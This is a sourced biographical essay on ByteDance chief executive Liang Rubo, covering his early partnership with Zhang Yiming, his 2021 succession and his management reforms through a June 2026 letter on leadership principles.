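# Liang Rubo: from ByteDance co-founder to chief executive

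## How did Liang Rubo come to co-found ByteDance?

Liang Rubo, a Chinese engineer and executive born in 1983, co-founded the internet company ByteDance in 2012 and became its chief executive in 2021. ByteDance is based in Beijing and employed about 120,000 people in 2025. Its first major product was Toutiao, a news app that picks articles for each reader by algorithm. It also runs the short-video app Douyin in China and its international counterpart, TikTok. Lark, called Feishu in China, is ByteDance's office software for messaging, documents and meetings. Since 2023 the company has also offered Doubao, an AI assistant for consumers in China.

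Liang founded ByteDance with Zhang Yiming, his university roommate, who ran the company for its first nine years. Zhang has given long interviews, but Liang has hardly spoken in public. In *Meet Liang Rubo, the ‘executor’ and former roommate of Zhang Yiming*, a profile for the news site KrASIA, Wu writes that Liang was never the main subject of press coverage before his promotion in May 2021. Wu knew of one direct quotation from him before that date, in a 2014 article by the Chinese outlet iHeima. The account of Liang's early career therefore relies heavily on what Zhang and ByteDance have said. The main other source is a set of American court files about the start-up where the two worked before ByteDance.

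### Nankai University and the shared computer

Liang and Zhang met in a dormitory at Nankai University in Tianjin. In 2002, Wu writes, someone stole the tower of Zhang's computer. Zhang asked Liang to pay for a new one, which they would connect to Zhang's monitor and share. Liang agreed, they took turns at the machine, and they became friends. They also played badminton and table tennis together. Wu gives no source for the theft story, but it is specific enough that it probably came from one of the two men.

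A computer was very useful to a student with Zhang's interests. In a 2018 public interview at Tsinghua University, translated in Pandaily's *Who is Zhang Yiming, Bytedance Global CEO, Maker of TikTok?*, Zhang said that anyone with a computer and an internet connection could learn computer science alone, and that even a student could release a product to many users. These possibilities drew him to the subject.

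The sources disagree about when the friendship began and what Liang studied. Wu writes that the two met as freshmen in 2002 and then spent four years together. But the company résumé reported in Caixin's *ByteDance Founder Zhang Yiming to Step Down as CEO* (2021) gives Liang's graduation year as 2005, so four years of study must have started in 2001. Zhang's interviewer at Tsinghua also dated Zhang's admission to 2001. Most likely, both men arrived in the autumn of 2001 and the theft happened in 2002, late in their first year or early in their second. This is an inference, since neither Wu nor Caixin gives the date of Liang's enrolment.

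Wu writes that the pair studied computer science, but the résumé lists Liang's major as microelectronics, the design and making of very small electronic circuits. Zhang's history may explain the discrepancy. He applied to study biology, but the university placed him in microelectronics. He recalled studying some computer science before he moved to software engineering in the second half of his second year, because he found too few chances to apply textbook knowledge. Wu's description therefore fits Zhang well, but the résumé is better evidence for Liang because it came from his employer and describes only him.

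After graduating, Liang worked as an engineer at an electronics company. Neither Wu nor Caixin names the company or mentions Liang studying after 2005. Almost nothing else is known about his next four years.

Zhang spent the same years moving between internet businesses. He was the first engineer at Kuxun, a travel search site, worked at Microsoft, and joined social networking ventures with Wang Xing, who later founded the delivery company Meituan. Kuxun's investors also backed Zhang's next company, which Liang joined.

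### 99fang

In 2009 Zhang became chief executive of 99fang (Jiujiufang in Chinese), a property search engine for home buyers, and invited Liang to join. Wu writes that Liang accepted without hesitation. The company offered its search through a website at first, and later through several phone apps as well.

The evidence conflicts on whether Liang and Zhang founded 99fang or took jobs at a company that was someone else's idea. The résumé credits them with founding it, CnTechPost repeats the claim, and Zhang wrote in his May 2021 letter to staff, which ByteDance published, that Liang had "previously helped me found another company". *TikTok’s Origin Story*, by Mara Hvistendahl and Lauren Hirsch in The New York Times in April 2024, gives a different account, drawn from court files in a lawsuit against Susquehanna International Group, Jeff Yass's American trading and investment firm. According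 to the text of that report on the website WebJosh, employees of Susquehanna's Chinese subsidiary came up with the idea for 99fang and chose its chief executive themselves. In one email they remarked that Zhang was not the company's "real founder".

Internal emails are usually better evidence than a résumé that a company hands out years later, although an investor's staff may also have overrated their own part. The dispute is mainly about Zhang and matters less for Liang, who joined because Zhang asked him to in either version. "Co-founder of 99fang" is best read as "early colleague". Wang and Yang's Reuters report on the 2021 succession, *ByteDance founder to step down as CEO, hand over to college roommate*, was more careful, saying only that Liang had worked with Zhang at the property website. Neither the résumé nor Wu's profile specifies what post Liang held there.

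Accounts of how 99fang fared also differ. Wu, citing the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, writes that by 2011 its app was among the most downloaded property apps in China. BestHub credits the company with five mobile apps and 1.5 million users in two years, but that figure is second-hand and should carry little weight. The New York Times wrote that 99fang "fizzled" as a property venture, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called it short-lived.

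Zhang said at Tsinghua that 99fang was doing fine when he chose to start another company, but that it then suffered badly and had to go to a different partner. If so, 99fang had found users but declined after the people running it turned to something else. Zhang has an obvious interest in saying he left a healthy company, but the download ranking gives his account some support.

### What ByteDance took from 99fang

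ByteDance's clearest inheritance from 99fang was its early staff. Zhang and Liang began work on Toutiao with fewer than ten colleagues from 99fang, by Wu's count, which roughly matches the team of ten listed in ByteDance's *Company Milestone Wall*, a page from a 2025 tour of the company. 99fang's investor, Susquehanna, also backed the new venture. Zhang took the idea to senior people at the firm in 2011, and it invested a little more than $2 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

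Zhang also had experience running a company. He described 99fang as a dress rehearsal for ByteDance because he had to make the decisions and do the hiring and firing himself, whereas in earlier jobs he could pass a problem up to his boss. Later in the same interview, in Pandaily's *Bytedance CEO Zhang Yiming at Tsinghua University*, he said the most important thing he learned at 99fang was to face uncertainty. There is no record of what Liang learned there.

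A jury heard arguments over whether the technology also carried over to ByteDance. Two former Susquehanna contractors had an agreement entitling them to part of the profits on certain investments. Their claim stemmed from Kuxun, and they argued that the agreement should also cover ByteDance because Zhang and the search technology closely connected Kuxun, 99fang and ByteDance. The firm's lawyer, Scott Edelman, replied that the agreement covered investments made from 2006 to 2008, and that Susquehanna invested in ByteDance in 2012. Edelman conceded "connections and similarities" between the three companies but denied that their open-source search software was identical, according to an earlier trial report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The newspaper reported in August 2025 that the case had been settled.

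Both sides had a financial interest in the answer, so their agreement that there were some links is more useful than what either of them argued. How far the links went depends partly on what Toutiao does. Users of a property search engine have to know roughly what to ask for, whereas Toutiao chooses articles for its readers without a request. Zhang explained at Tsinghua that the system groups people who share characteristics and recommends to each of them what suits the group, and that its engineers can widen or narrow the groups. If the groups are too narrow, readers see only a small part of the news, and if they are too broad, the recommendations don't suit individual readers.

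Nobody on the early staff knew how to build such a system. The newsletter Tech Buzz China, which annotated the Pandaily translation, adds that Zhang taught himself from online material because no detailed reference text existed in Chinese. Software for collecting and sorting web pages could have served both companies, and the team probably reused something, since it moved straight from one to the other. But the part of Toutiao that made it different from a search engine seems to have been new.

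### The flat in Zhongguancun

Zhang left a working business because of smartphones. He said that by the end of 2011 he had concluded they would replace paper as the medium for all kinds of information. A property service could take only one part of that market, and chances to build a general platform were rare. Tech Buzz China questions whether Zhang, as founders often do, recalls his foresight as clearer than it was, but adds that his earlier interviews were largely consistent with the story and that his social media posts from the time seem to support it.

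Zhang again took Liang with him. The two became roommates for a second time, renting a four-bedroom apartment in Zhongguancun, the technology district in northwest Beijing. Wu writes that in 2012 they worked on 99fang during the day and on Toutiao at night. This let them build Toutiao before they gave up 99fang, but it also helps explain why 99fang suffered.

Zhang's 2021 letter is the best evidence of what Liang did in those months. Zhang wrote that from the first day Liang finished Zhang's code for new systems and bought and installed the servers, and that he later worked on recruitment and company policies. Zhang was bound to be generous when introducing his successor, but these tasks are humble and specific, which makes them more believable than general praise. The servers were in Tianjin, and according to Wu, Liang and Zhang used to compete on the way back to Beijing at reciting the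 stations on the line from memory. Liang was usually faster and Zhang more accurate.

The sources credit Zhang with the idea, the timing and the approach to Susquehanna. Liang was responsible for getting the product built. That is a narrower role than "co-founder" may suggest, but nobody seems to dispute the title, which Zhang's letter and ByteDance's account of its own history both use. Wu calls Liang the company's first chief technology officer, but the résumé lists him as head of product research and development from 2012 to 2016, the first of several posts he held before he succeeded Zhang.

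ByteDance dates its founding to March 2012, both on the Milestone Wall and on its corporate website. Wu places both the founding and the launch of Toutiao in August, but the company's date is preferable because the team released other apps before Toutiao. ByteDance counts twelve of these, all meant to test the market. The first was Neihan Duanzi, for sharing jokes and funny pictures.

ByteDance says Toutiao followed in July 2012. Wu and some other sources date the launch to August, but Science and Technology Daily (2014), a Chinese newspaper writing less than two years after the event, also gives July. The same article reported that the company had stopped updating all the early apps it listed except Toutiao and Neihan Duanzi, and that ByteDance had just raised $100 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Sequoia. After Sequoia's investment, iHeima interviewed Liang as Zhang Yiming's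 university roommate.

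## Why did ByteDance choose Liang as chief executive in 2021?

On 20 May 2021 Zhang told ByteDance's staff that Liang would replace him as chief executive. His stated reason was that Liang was the better manager. The choice put an old friend with almost no public profile in charge of a company under pressure from regulators in China and abroad. Zhang did not mention that pressure in his letter to staff, but two of ByteDance's investors thought it explained his decision. The letter is the only first-hand account of how he chose Liang, so it needs checking against Liang's record and what other people said at the time.

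### Product development, Lark and human resources

Liang's first post was head of product research and development, from 2012 to 2016. According to CnTechPost, his main responsibilities were Toutiao, the advertising system, and the user growth system (the tools for attracting and keeping users). Advertising paid for the company's expansion. Toutiao's annual revenue reached about 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in 2016, according to *ByteDance and the Rise of Three Zhangs*, an analysis for the business site EqualOcean (Tuna, 2020). Tuna credits that income to Zhang Lidong, a former reporter who joined in 2013 to make money from Toutiao. Both accounts can be right if Zhang Lidong ran ad sales while Liang's engineers built the software behind them.

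Some descriptions of this period overstate Liang's part. Wu calls him chief technology officer, which is probably a loose name for head of research and development, the title that both Zhang's letter and the résumé give him. Wu also writes that Liang led the development of Douyin. But neither Zhang nor the résumé connects him with Douyin, and he moved to another post in 2016. Tuna names Kelly Zhang, later the head of ByteDance's China business, as one of the app's creators. Liang may have worked on systems that Douyin used, but there is little sign that he led its development.

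In 2016 Liang took charge of Lark and of a unit called efficiency engineering. ByteDance's own staff used Lark first, and the company later opened it to the public. CnTechPost does not explain what efficiency engineering covered, but the name and the pairing with Lark suggest internal software for getting work done faster. The move shifted Liang's focus from consumer apps to how a large company runs.

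His third post was head of human resources, though sources disagree on when he got it. Wu, relying on an analysis by the technology news site The Information, writes that he was appointed in 2019 and had not reported directly to Zhang before then. The résumé that Caixin obtained gives 2020, as does KrASIA's *From Colin Huang to Zhang Yiming*, a translation of a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, which adds that Liang took over from Hua Wei. Wu herself later places the appointment around March 2020. The later date has better support, but a person close to ByteDance told Fortune China in 2021 that Liang had spent the previous two years running legal affairs, internal communications, logistics and human resources. He may have taken on some of these duties in 2019 and the formal title in 2020.

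The company was growing very quickly by then. Caixin's *ByteDance Promotes Two Execs to Run China Business, as Founder Looks Outward* (2020) reports that in March 2020 Zhang set a target of 100,000 employees by the end of the year, up from 60,000. Wu writes that staff numbers rose from 60,000 to 100,000 between March 2020 and March 2021, a net gain of roughly 110 people a day, so ByteDance met the target at most about three months late. Liang deserves some credit for keeping the company working as it grew, but Zhang had set the goal, and Tuna expected Zhang Lidong to supervise human resources in China.

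The fullest description of the job is Source Code Capital's *Liang Rubo*, the transcript of a talk he gave to entrepreneurs later in 2021, when he was already chief executive. He argued that growing companies add rules to keep order, and that employees then follow the rules instead of looking for a better solution. ByteDance tried to leave decisions to managers and use software to check the results. It had no written standard for each job level and no special promotion committee, so managers compared employees with one another. The software suggested a range for each person's salary and bonus. Managers could go above the range but had to give reasons for unusual increases, and the company then tracked how the better-paid employees performed.

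Liang admitted that this didn't always work. One manager lost a very good graduate to a company offering almost double the salary because he thought the top of the suggested range was a hard limit. Liang was surprised that someone with several years at ByteDance did not know he could exceed it. A retelling in O'Reilly's *Organization*, a chapter of *Seeing the Unseen*, attributes the loss to the limits of the system, but in the transcript Liang describes a misunderstanding. He also conceded that few rules mean more meetings and can make the company less efficient.

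Liang gave the talk after his promotion, so it cannot have influenced the choice. It shows how his second and third posts were related, because the approach depended on both good internal software and close attention to people. He also said the approach carried out Zhang's principle of "Context, not Control", under which a company gives employees more information instead of more rules. If Liang already held these views in the spring, Zhang could expect him to keep running ByteDance in the same way.

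### The two letters of 20 May

Most of Zhang's letter, which ByteDance published in full, is about Zhang himself. He felt he had achieved less than he had hoped in finding new strategic opportunities, managing the organisation, and social responsibility. He had followed machine learning closely until 2017, but since then he had bookmarked articles without getting far into them, and he sometimes struggled to keep up in technology meetings. He worried that he was still relying on ideas he had formed before he started the company.

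Zhang wrote that as a company grows, its chief executive can end up listening to presentations, handling approvals and making decisions reactively. That leaves little time to learn anything new, so the company depends too much on the ideas it already has. He wanted to give up daily management to study long-term questions, which meant someone else had to take it over.

"I lack some of the skills that make an ideal manager," Zhang wrote. He said he preferred analysing organisations to managing people and was not very social. He credited Liang with strengths in "management, organization, and social engagement", which closely match his own stated weaknesses. As evidence, he cited Liang's three posts and early work on code, servers and recruitment. The work on code and servers shows loyalty and a willingness to do dull work, but the recruitment policies and management systems Liang developed are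 more relevant to running a company of 100,000 people.

Zhang's reasons for leaving are more convincing than his reasons for promoting Liang. ByteDance must have had other executives who could manage people, and he did not compare Liang with any of them. His point about social skills is also open to doubt. Former colleagues described Liang to LatePost as intelligent, humble and not aggressive, and the reporters remarked that Zhang fitted the same description. Still, Zhang had known Liang for almost twenty years and could judge better than the reporters which of the two was more at ease with people.

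Zhang wrote that he first discussed the idea with a small group in March 2021. According to the report translated by KrASIA, Liang had been travelling between Beijing and Singapore since the start of the year to build a management team there. This may have been a trial for the top job, but it could equally have been ordinary work for a head of human resources, since ByteDance was expanding its international team in Singapore and TikTok's new chief executive had started work there.

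Liang sent his letter within twenty minutes of Zhang's, so he had presumably prepared it in advance. In the passages that Wu translated, he wrote that he had felt "very lucky to be rooted in technology, products, and management" while Zhang stood in front of him and dealt with the difficulties. Zhang now needed time for work that was important but not urgent, so Liang would take over his responsibilities. Wang and Yang, who saw the memo, quote him calling the role a "huge challenge" that put "a lot of pressure" on him. But he was confident that he and his colleagues could "continue making breakthroughs and reach new heights" (Cheng, 2021, *ByteDance CEO Zhang hands over baton to Liang*).

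In these passages, Liang explained the change entirely by what Zhang needed. He didn't present a plan for the company or claim to be the best candidate. His explanation agrees with Zhang's, but it isn't independent evidence because the two men had obviously coordinated their letters.

### Kelly Zhang and Zhang Lidong

Feng and Qu reported in the South China Morning Post article *Who Zhang Yiming is and how he grew ByteDance and TikTok* that the announcement surprised ByteDance's employees. According to LatePost, perhaps the only hint was that Zhang had stopped updating his OKRs at the beginning of the year (objectives and key results, a list of goals and measures of progress).

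The choice of successor was also unexpected. In March 2020 Zhang Yiming had put two other executives in charge of the China business so that he could concentrate on the rest of the world. Kelly Zhang, the head of Douyin, became chief executive of the China business and took responsibility for products. Zhang Lidong became its chairman, and ByteDance (2020) listed strategy, advertising and other sales, legal affairs and finance among his duties. Wu writes that many people tried to guess which of the two would become Zhang Yiming's second in command, and that few considered Liang.

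Kelly Zhang and Zhang Lidong both had records that outsiders could measure. Tuna writes that Douyin grew from around 250 million daily users in China at the start of 2019 to 400 million a year later, and calls Kelly Zhang the company's "product guru". For Zhang Lidong, the measure was advertising revenue. Liang had spent the same years on internal software and hiring, which are hard to judge from outside. The person who spoke to Fortune China said Liang had been less a product developer than a "housekeeper for corporate".

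That was a reasonable description of the two years it covered, but it left out Liang's four years in charge of product development and his work on Lark. It is also a weaker objection to his promotion than it sounds, because the job Zhang wanted to give up consisted of presentations, approvals and managing people, which is much closer to housekeeping than to inventing apps. Liang had already run the company's legal, personnel and communications departments, so he was well prepared for it.

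ByteDance also had reasons to pass over the other two. An employee told LatePost that both were strong-willed, had a sharp business sense, and were very different from Liang in personality. Others complained that the commercial departments had drifted away from the engineers and operated like an independent company, with their own culture and way of assessing staff. Zhang Yiming had little interest in sales. Promoting Zhang Lidong would have put the head of the commercial side in charge of everyone else, and promoting either would have set one above the other after a year as equals, whereas both could keep their positions under Liang.

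ByteDance had good reason to keep Kelly Zhang and Zhang Lidong in their existing jobs. According to Bloomberg's *ByteDance founder steps down as CEO ahead of mega IPO* (2021), the company wanted to raise advertising revenue in China, excluding TikTok, from 183 billion yuan in 2020 to 260 billion in 2021, and to more than triple the value of goods sold through its e-commerce business. Those goals depended heavily on the two executives. Zhang Yiming never gave this as a reason, so it remains an inference, but it helps to explain why the best-known candidates did not become chief executive.

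### Pressure from regulators

Two investors, whom The Information did not name, told the publication that they supported the change but called it an unfortunate and necessary response to the Chinese government's crackdown on powerful technology companies and their founders. Zhang owned more than 20% of ByteDance, and a stock market listing would probably have made him the richest person in China. The investors said that he and the company could have become a bigger target if he had stayed on as chief executive.

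The timing of Zhang's resignation supports a link to regulatory pressure. Chinese regulators suspended the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in 2020 and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in April 2021. Several founders of other Chinese technology companies gave up senior posts in the same period. Competitors also told LatePost that resigning would partly protect Zhang from conflicts with governments at home and abroad. ByteDance did not respond when Caixin asked whether the decision was related to the investigations.

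Stepping down, however, gave Zhang only limited protection. People with knowledge of the matter had told Reuters that he held more than half of the voting rights, and his letter did not offer to give them up. His complaints about the job were also too detailed to look like a pretext. He had begun delegating with the March 2020 appointments, months before the government moved against Ant. The most likely explanation is that he wanted to leave daily management anyway and the crackdown made it more urgent.

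Other explanations fit Liang less well. Zhou Xibing, an analyst who follows TikTok, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that investors might have forced the change because a listing called for a more business-minded leader, and that ByteDance needed someone who could speak to Western audiences. Liang was an engineer who had hardly ever given an interview. Shou Zi Chew was a more obvious choice on both counts. He had handled the Hong Kong listing of the electronics company Xiaomi, and ByteDance had hired him that spring as chief financial officer before also making him head of TikTok. A founder who wanted less government attention had more reason to pick a loyal, little-known colleague.

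### When Liang took over

Sources disagree about when Liang became chief executive. The résumé gives 20 May 2021, the day of the announcement. But Lv (2021), in *HR Chief Liang Rubo to Lead ByteDance After Zhang Yiming Steps Down*, wrote that day that Zhang would step down by the end of the year, and Cheng also put the handover later in 2021. In November, Verdict still called Liang the "soon-to-be CEO".

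ByteDance caused the confusion by announcing together that Liang would be the new chief executive, that he and Zhang would work side by side for six months, and that Zhang would move to a strategy role at the end of the year. CnTechPost adds that the two would finish transferring the chief executive's responsibilities by then. Liang most likely held the title from 20 May and took over the work in stages. Most reports from November 2021 agree. *ByteDance Founder Quits Board, Source Says* (Murphy and Ding, 2021) states that he had replaced Zhang in May.

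By that time Liang had also succeeded Zhang as chairman of the five-person board, according to a source quoted in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming steps down as chairman, leaves board* (Yang and Acharya, 2021). The source said Zhang would still move to the strategy role at the end of the year.

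## How has Liang changed the way ByteDance is managed?

ByteDance became slower as it grew, and Liang has spent much of his time as chief executive on that problem. He has regrouped its businesses, cut back projects and staff, and twice revised the standards for its managers. Most of the evidence comes from memos and speeches that ByteDance published or reporters saw, so it covers his reasons far more fully than the results.

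### Six business units

On 2 November 2021, around the time he became chairman, Liang sent staff a memo that divided ByteDance into six business units. "Leaders of these business units will report to me," he wrote, according to CGTN's *ByteDance to establish six business units in reorganization* (2021).

Douyin became the unit for the company's Chinese content apps, including Toutiao, the video platform Xigua, and search. Kelly Zhang, who already ran those products, led it. TikTok stayed under Shou Zi Chew and was also to support cross-border e-commerce. Lark became a unit too. Vice-president Xie Xin had overseen it since at least March 2020, when KrASIA described the earlier structure. Dali Education absorbed the department that trained ByteDance's own employees, to make it a vocational education business. Nuverse developed games. The remaining unit sold computing and recommendation algorithms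 to other companies. CGTN calls it BytePlus, but KrASIA names Volcano Engine as its core.

Chew gave up his other job as chief financial officer to concentrate on TikTok. The memo named no replacement, and according to Bloomberg (2021), the finance department would report directly to Liang.

Liang said he wanted to put closely related businesses and teams together. Verdict also quotes him as writing that the maturing business lines "need flexibility to address their own unique challenges". The 2020 split between Kelly Zhang and Zhang Lidong had divided the China business by function. A unit built around a product can settle more of its problems internally, which is probably what Liang meant by flexibility. But anything the unit heads could not agree on now went to him.

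The memo came at a difficult time. KrASIA, citing 36Kr, put Douyin's daily users at 640 million in September 2021, only slightly more than a year earlier. Regulation had also forced ByteDance to shrink its finance, education and games businesses. Dali had already laid off most of its staff after the government's crackdown on private tutoring companies. Global Times reported that October that ByteDance had confirmed layoffs in games and education and described them as normal. For Dali, at least, the new structure was partly a way to find a use for what remained of the business.

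There is little evidence that the units made decisions faster, and not all of them lasted. Caixin (2026) reported that in July 2026 ByteDance dissolved Lark as a separate business and divided its teams between Doubao and Volcano Engine.

### Cuts and a new culture in 2022

In January 2022 ByteDance broke up its strategic investment team and moved about a hundred employees to other posts. According to Li (2022) in the technology outlet TMTPost, it did so because it had decided to invest less in areas that had little to do with its own businesses. The move affected a tiny share of the company's staff, but it ended a central team whose work could lead ByteDance into unrelated fields.

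Liang spoke more bluntly about the company's size at the end of the year, telling employees that ByteDance needed to "get fit and beef up the muscle". The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance CEO wants to whip employees into shape* took this as a hint at job cuts. On 14 December he reportedly said that changes to personnel and structure would continue but by milder methods, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's Douyin Group Adjusts Organizational Structure*. "Milder" suggests he knew employees had found the earlier changes harsh. Two days later the Chinese outlet Jiemian reported that Han Shangyou would run the Douyin app, its livestreaming in China and its local services, and would still answer to Kelly Zhang.

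Neither remark included a number of jobs, but the total workforce provides a rough check. ByteDance had nearly 160,000 employees when Liang updated the company's culture in 2022 and about 120,000 in 2025. That is a fall of about a quarter if both figures count the same kinds of staff, which they may not. Even if the fall is real, most of it could have happened after 2022.

Liang announced the culture update in a letter to all staff, which Pandaily's *ByteDance Updates Corporate Culture* summarises. He worried that ByteDance would catch "the disease of big companies", meaning that it would waste resources and act slowly. He also wondered whether it had fallen into a "resource curse", a term economists use for countries whose natural wealth seems to hold back their development. He meant that ByteDance might have so much money and so many people that it no longer had to be inventive. His remedy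 was to behave like a healthy start-up, so he moved "Always Day 1" from fifth to first place in ByteStyle, the company's code of conduct, and "Champion Diversity & Inclusion" from last to second.

Liang expanded "Be courageous" into "Be Grounded & Courageous" and encouraged employees to get to the bottom of things, even if they had to ask "stupid" questions. He also said that "Aim for the Highest" meant looking more widely for the best solution, not perfecting unimportant details.

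"Growing Together" was the only new line. ByteDance had included "engagement" in its performance reviews, and Liang wrote that employees had wrongly taken this to mean longer hours. His explanation is believable because, as KrASIA reported in November 2021, ByteDance had already limited office hours to between 10 a.m. and 7 p.m., five days a week, and required special permission for overtime.

Liang added two requirements for managers, resilience and results, meaning that they had to lead their teams through difficulties and still reach their goals. Some employees doubted that the company would follow its own code. According to Pandaily, many said that "Be Candid & Clear" had hardly changed, but that ByteDance had held only one meeting, in March, apparently meaning one where staff could speak openly.

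### The January 2024 speech

Liang made his harshest criticism of ByteDance at a company-wide meeting on 30 January 2024. He told employees that the company had become slow and inefficient while competition was growing, and that they lacked a sense of crisis. The South China Morning Post reported that neither Zhang Yiming, by then an adviser to Liang, nor any Douyin executive spoke.

In *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave*, Lim (2024) reported for Fortune on excerpts of Liang's remarks that ByteDance had posted on its WeChat account. Liang warned that inefficiency and slowness would make ByteDance a "mediocre organization". As an example, he described a task that a team had estimated at 1,000 person-days, which a detailed review cut to 15. A cut that large suggests that the team had planned badly or that the review found a much simpler way to do the job. But it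 was one case, which Liang had presumably picked because it was extreme, so it is weak evidence of how much effort ByteDance wasted overall.

He also complained that employees were "not sensitive enough to external changes" and had started discussing ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, only in 2023. This sounds unfair if he meant the chatbot itself, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, but the criticism is much stronger if he meant the GPT models behind it, which OpenAI had been publishing since 2018. Liang had been chief executive for about a year and a half when ChatGPT came out, so he shared the responsibility for noticing late.

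Liang's three priorities for 2024 were a stronger sense of crisis, more corporate social responsibility, and a focus on a few key businesses. He also repeated the instruction to stay "always day one".

Such warnings were common among Chinese technology companies that winter. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, had called for reform at the company in November, and Richard Liu of the online retailer JD.com had since told employees not to slack off. In the same week as Liang's speech, Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, said its games business had "achieved nothing" in the previous year. Liang's tone was therefore partly typical of the industry, but the example of the 1,000 days and the complaint about ChatGPT were specific to ByteDance. He would not have needed to publish them if he had only wanted to sound tough.

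Within ten days of Liang's speech, Kelly Zhang stepped down as chief executive of Douyin Group to work on the video editor CapCut and other AI projects, according to KrASIA's *Five young executives assume leadership at Douyin Group after Kelly Zhang’s departure* (2024). ByteDance left her post empty and split the leadership among five executives. The change fits Liang's call for focus and his worry about AI, though ByteDance must have planned it before the speech.

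### The letter of 29 June 2026

Late on 29 June 2026, Liang sent all staff a letter revising the leadership principles, ByteDance's written standards for managers, which he had last changed in 2022. *时隔四年，字节跳动CEO梁汝波再发全员信*, a Jiemian report carried by the Securities Times, has the longest quotations from the letter. Liang said he updated the principles because of changes in the industry and the needs of the organisation. He kept the company's mission of inspiring creativity and enriching life, and said ByteDance had always pursued it by turning computing into intelligence, then using that intelligence to improve people's creativity and experience.

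There are ten principles in the new version. Yang Liang (2026), in *字节CEO梁汝波发全员信*, reproduces the list of main changes from the letter:

- Liang added two phrases, "做有高度的事" (roughly, "do high-level work") and "敢于设定高目标" ("dare to set high goals").
- He made separate principles of having a sense of crisis with an outside perspective, and of going to the front line.
- He emphasised "Context over Control", a phrase he gave in English.

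TikTok's *Our philosophy* gives the company's English wording of all ten principles. The page is undated, but its list has the same separate entries, so it is almost certainly the revised version. One principle, "Set Ambitious Goals, Be Resilient, and Achieve Results", now combines high goals with the resilience and results that Liang asked of managers in 2022. Another requires managers to learn about changes outside the company and not depend on internal information, which essentially turns Liang's complaint of January 2024 into a standard for every manager.

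Under "Context over Control", managers have to make sure people have enough information to do their work and understand the reasons for it. They should invite everyone to contribute ideas, prevent any one person from dominating, and make decisions only when they know enough.

Liang gave an example in his 2021 talk, *How An Organization of Over 100,000 Employees Maintain its Vitality?* Someone at ByteDance found decision-making unclear and proposed that a higher level of management step in with a solution whenever a team could not agree within two days. ByteDance rejected the idea because one such rule would lead to many more. It preferred to remind people that they were responsible for keeping work moving. The drawback is that a disagreement can last much longer than two days.

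Zhang's older phrase was "Context, not Control", an idea Liang traced to Netflix in the talk. "Over" is weaker than "not" because it allows some control as long as information comes first. The new wording fits the separate principle "Be Hands-On", under which managers who delegate a task must still follow its progress, correct mistakes early and step in if necessary. The principles include no test for when helpful checking becomes control, so managers have to judge that themselves.

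### Promotion and appraisal

According to the Securities Times, the letter made the ten principles core criteria for promoting managers and appraising them each year. ByteDance would also change the duties of managers who failed to deliver or lost touch with the business. The Shanghai Securities News, in *时隔四年，字节跳动新调整* (2026), reports that the principles would apply from the 2026 half-year appraisals. Both reports could be right if ByteDance introduced the criteria in the middle of the year and kept them for the annual review.

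Liang had described a looser appraisal system in 2021, with no fixed quotas for good and bad ratings. In appraisal meetings, managers looked more closely at anyone whose performance was consistently high, consistently low or suddenly different. ByteDance also judged whole teams on how much they had contributed, not just on business figures, because a team running an established product can post strong figures without doing much.

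The 2026 principles are compatible with this approach, because "high-level work" and "high goals" are still open to discussion. But in 2021 Liang also warned against managers who hide behind rules, such as one who tells an employee that the work was good but the guidelines required a lower rating. Ten written criteria could give managers the same excuse if they treat them as a form to fill in.

### Slogans and middle managers

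Many of the tougher demands that the press attributed to the letter do not appear in the passages quoted from it. The Securities Times wrote that managers had to cut layers of approval, repeated meetings and useless reports, and that middle and senior managers could no longer sit in their offices reading reports. Wang Xiaojuan (2026) wrote in *字节梁汝波发布全员邮件 强调AI时代的新领导力原则* that middle managers who only pass on information would steadily lose their value to the organisation, and that this was why ByteDance planned a flatter structure.

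The English principles are much gentler. Managers should stay hands-on "whenever needed" and seek first-hand information, and under the general code of conduct all staff should reduce unnecessary procedures. The two Chinese reports share several phrases almost word for word, so they probably had a common source, possibly a part of the letter that nobody quoted directly, and should count as one piece of evidence. Until someone publishes the full text, the demand for fewer approvals and meetings is only plausible, and Wang's prediction about middle managers is better read as interpretation.

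Banjun and Huahua (2026), in *梁汝波亲手拆掉旧字节*, rejected the idea that Liang wanted to get rid of middle managers as such. They argued that AI can now relay information up and down a company, so the managers at risk are those who do little else, while people who set goals, allocate resources or shape the culture would still be needed. Their reading is closer to the principles than Wang's, but it would not reassure many middle managers, since passing on information is much of their job in any large company.

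Another fair objection is that Liang keeps giving the same message, which he would have less need to do if his earlier campaigns had worked well. He criticized slowness and complacency in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The slogans have also changed. TikTok's current list puts "courageous" with "Aim for the Highest" and "grounded" under a different heading, separating two words he had combined in 2022.

In his 2021 talk, Liang compared managers' wish for clearer rules to gravity, saying that it pulls every organisation towards rigidity and that a company has to keep resisting it. This would partly explain why he repeats his campaigns, since repetition would be normal maintenance. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the campaigns hard to judge, because he would repeat them whether they succeeded or failed. The link to promotion and appraisal is a better reason to take the 2026 version seriously,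 because managers can ignore a slogan more easily than a criterion that affects their careers.

Chaojujiao (2026), in *梁汝波相信AI还是字节人？*, saw signs that ByteDance was already replacing managers. In April 2026 it brought in an executive from its free-novel app to run Douyin's livestreaming and demoted the previous head, who left in July. TikTok's head of product strategy left in early June, and the head of content for Douyin's e-commerce business left in July. Chaojujiao argued that ByteDance now preferred managers who knew how to increase revenue or had used AI over those who had built its products or come from investment firms. Chaojujiao relied on other outlets for the departures and inferred the motives from the managers' careers. Two of the changes began before Liang's letter of 29 June, so the letter cannot have caused them, though Liang may have been writing down a standard that ByteDance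 had already started to apply.

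## What does Liang decide at ByteDance today?

As chief executive, Liang manages the heads of ByteDance's main businesses, including TikTok and AI research. Zhang holds no executive post, but he controls the company through his shares, and in July 2026 he told its AI researchers how not to train their models. Who makes the decisions therefore matters most in AI, which Liang calls the most important thing ByteDance is doing.

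### The executives under Liang

Twelve executives reported to Liang in March 2025, according to an organisation chart by The Information. Many were veterans who had helped build the China business. Shou Zi Chew was among the twelve, although he did not oversee all of TikTok's operations. Liang has reorganised the company since then, so the number may have changed.

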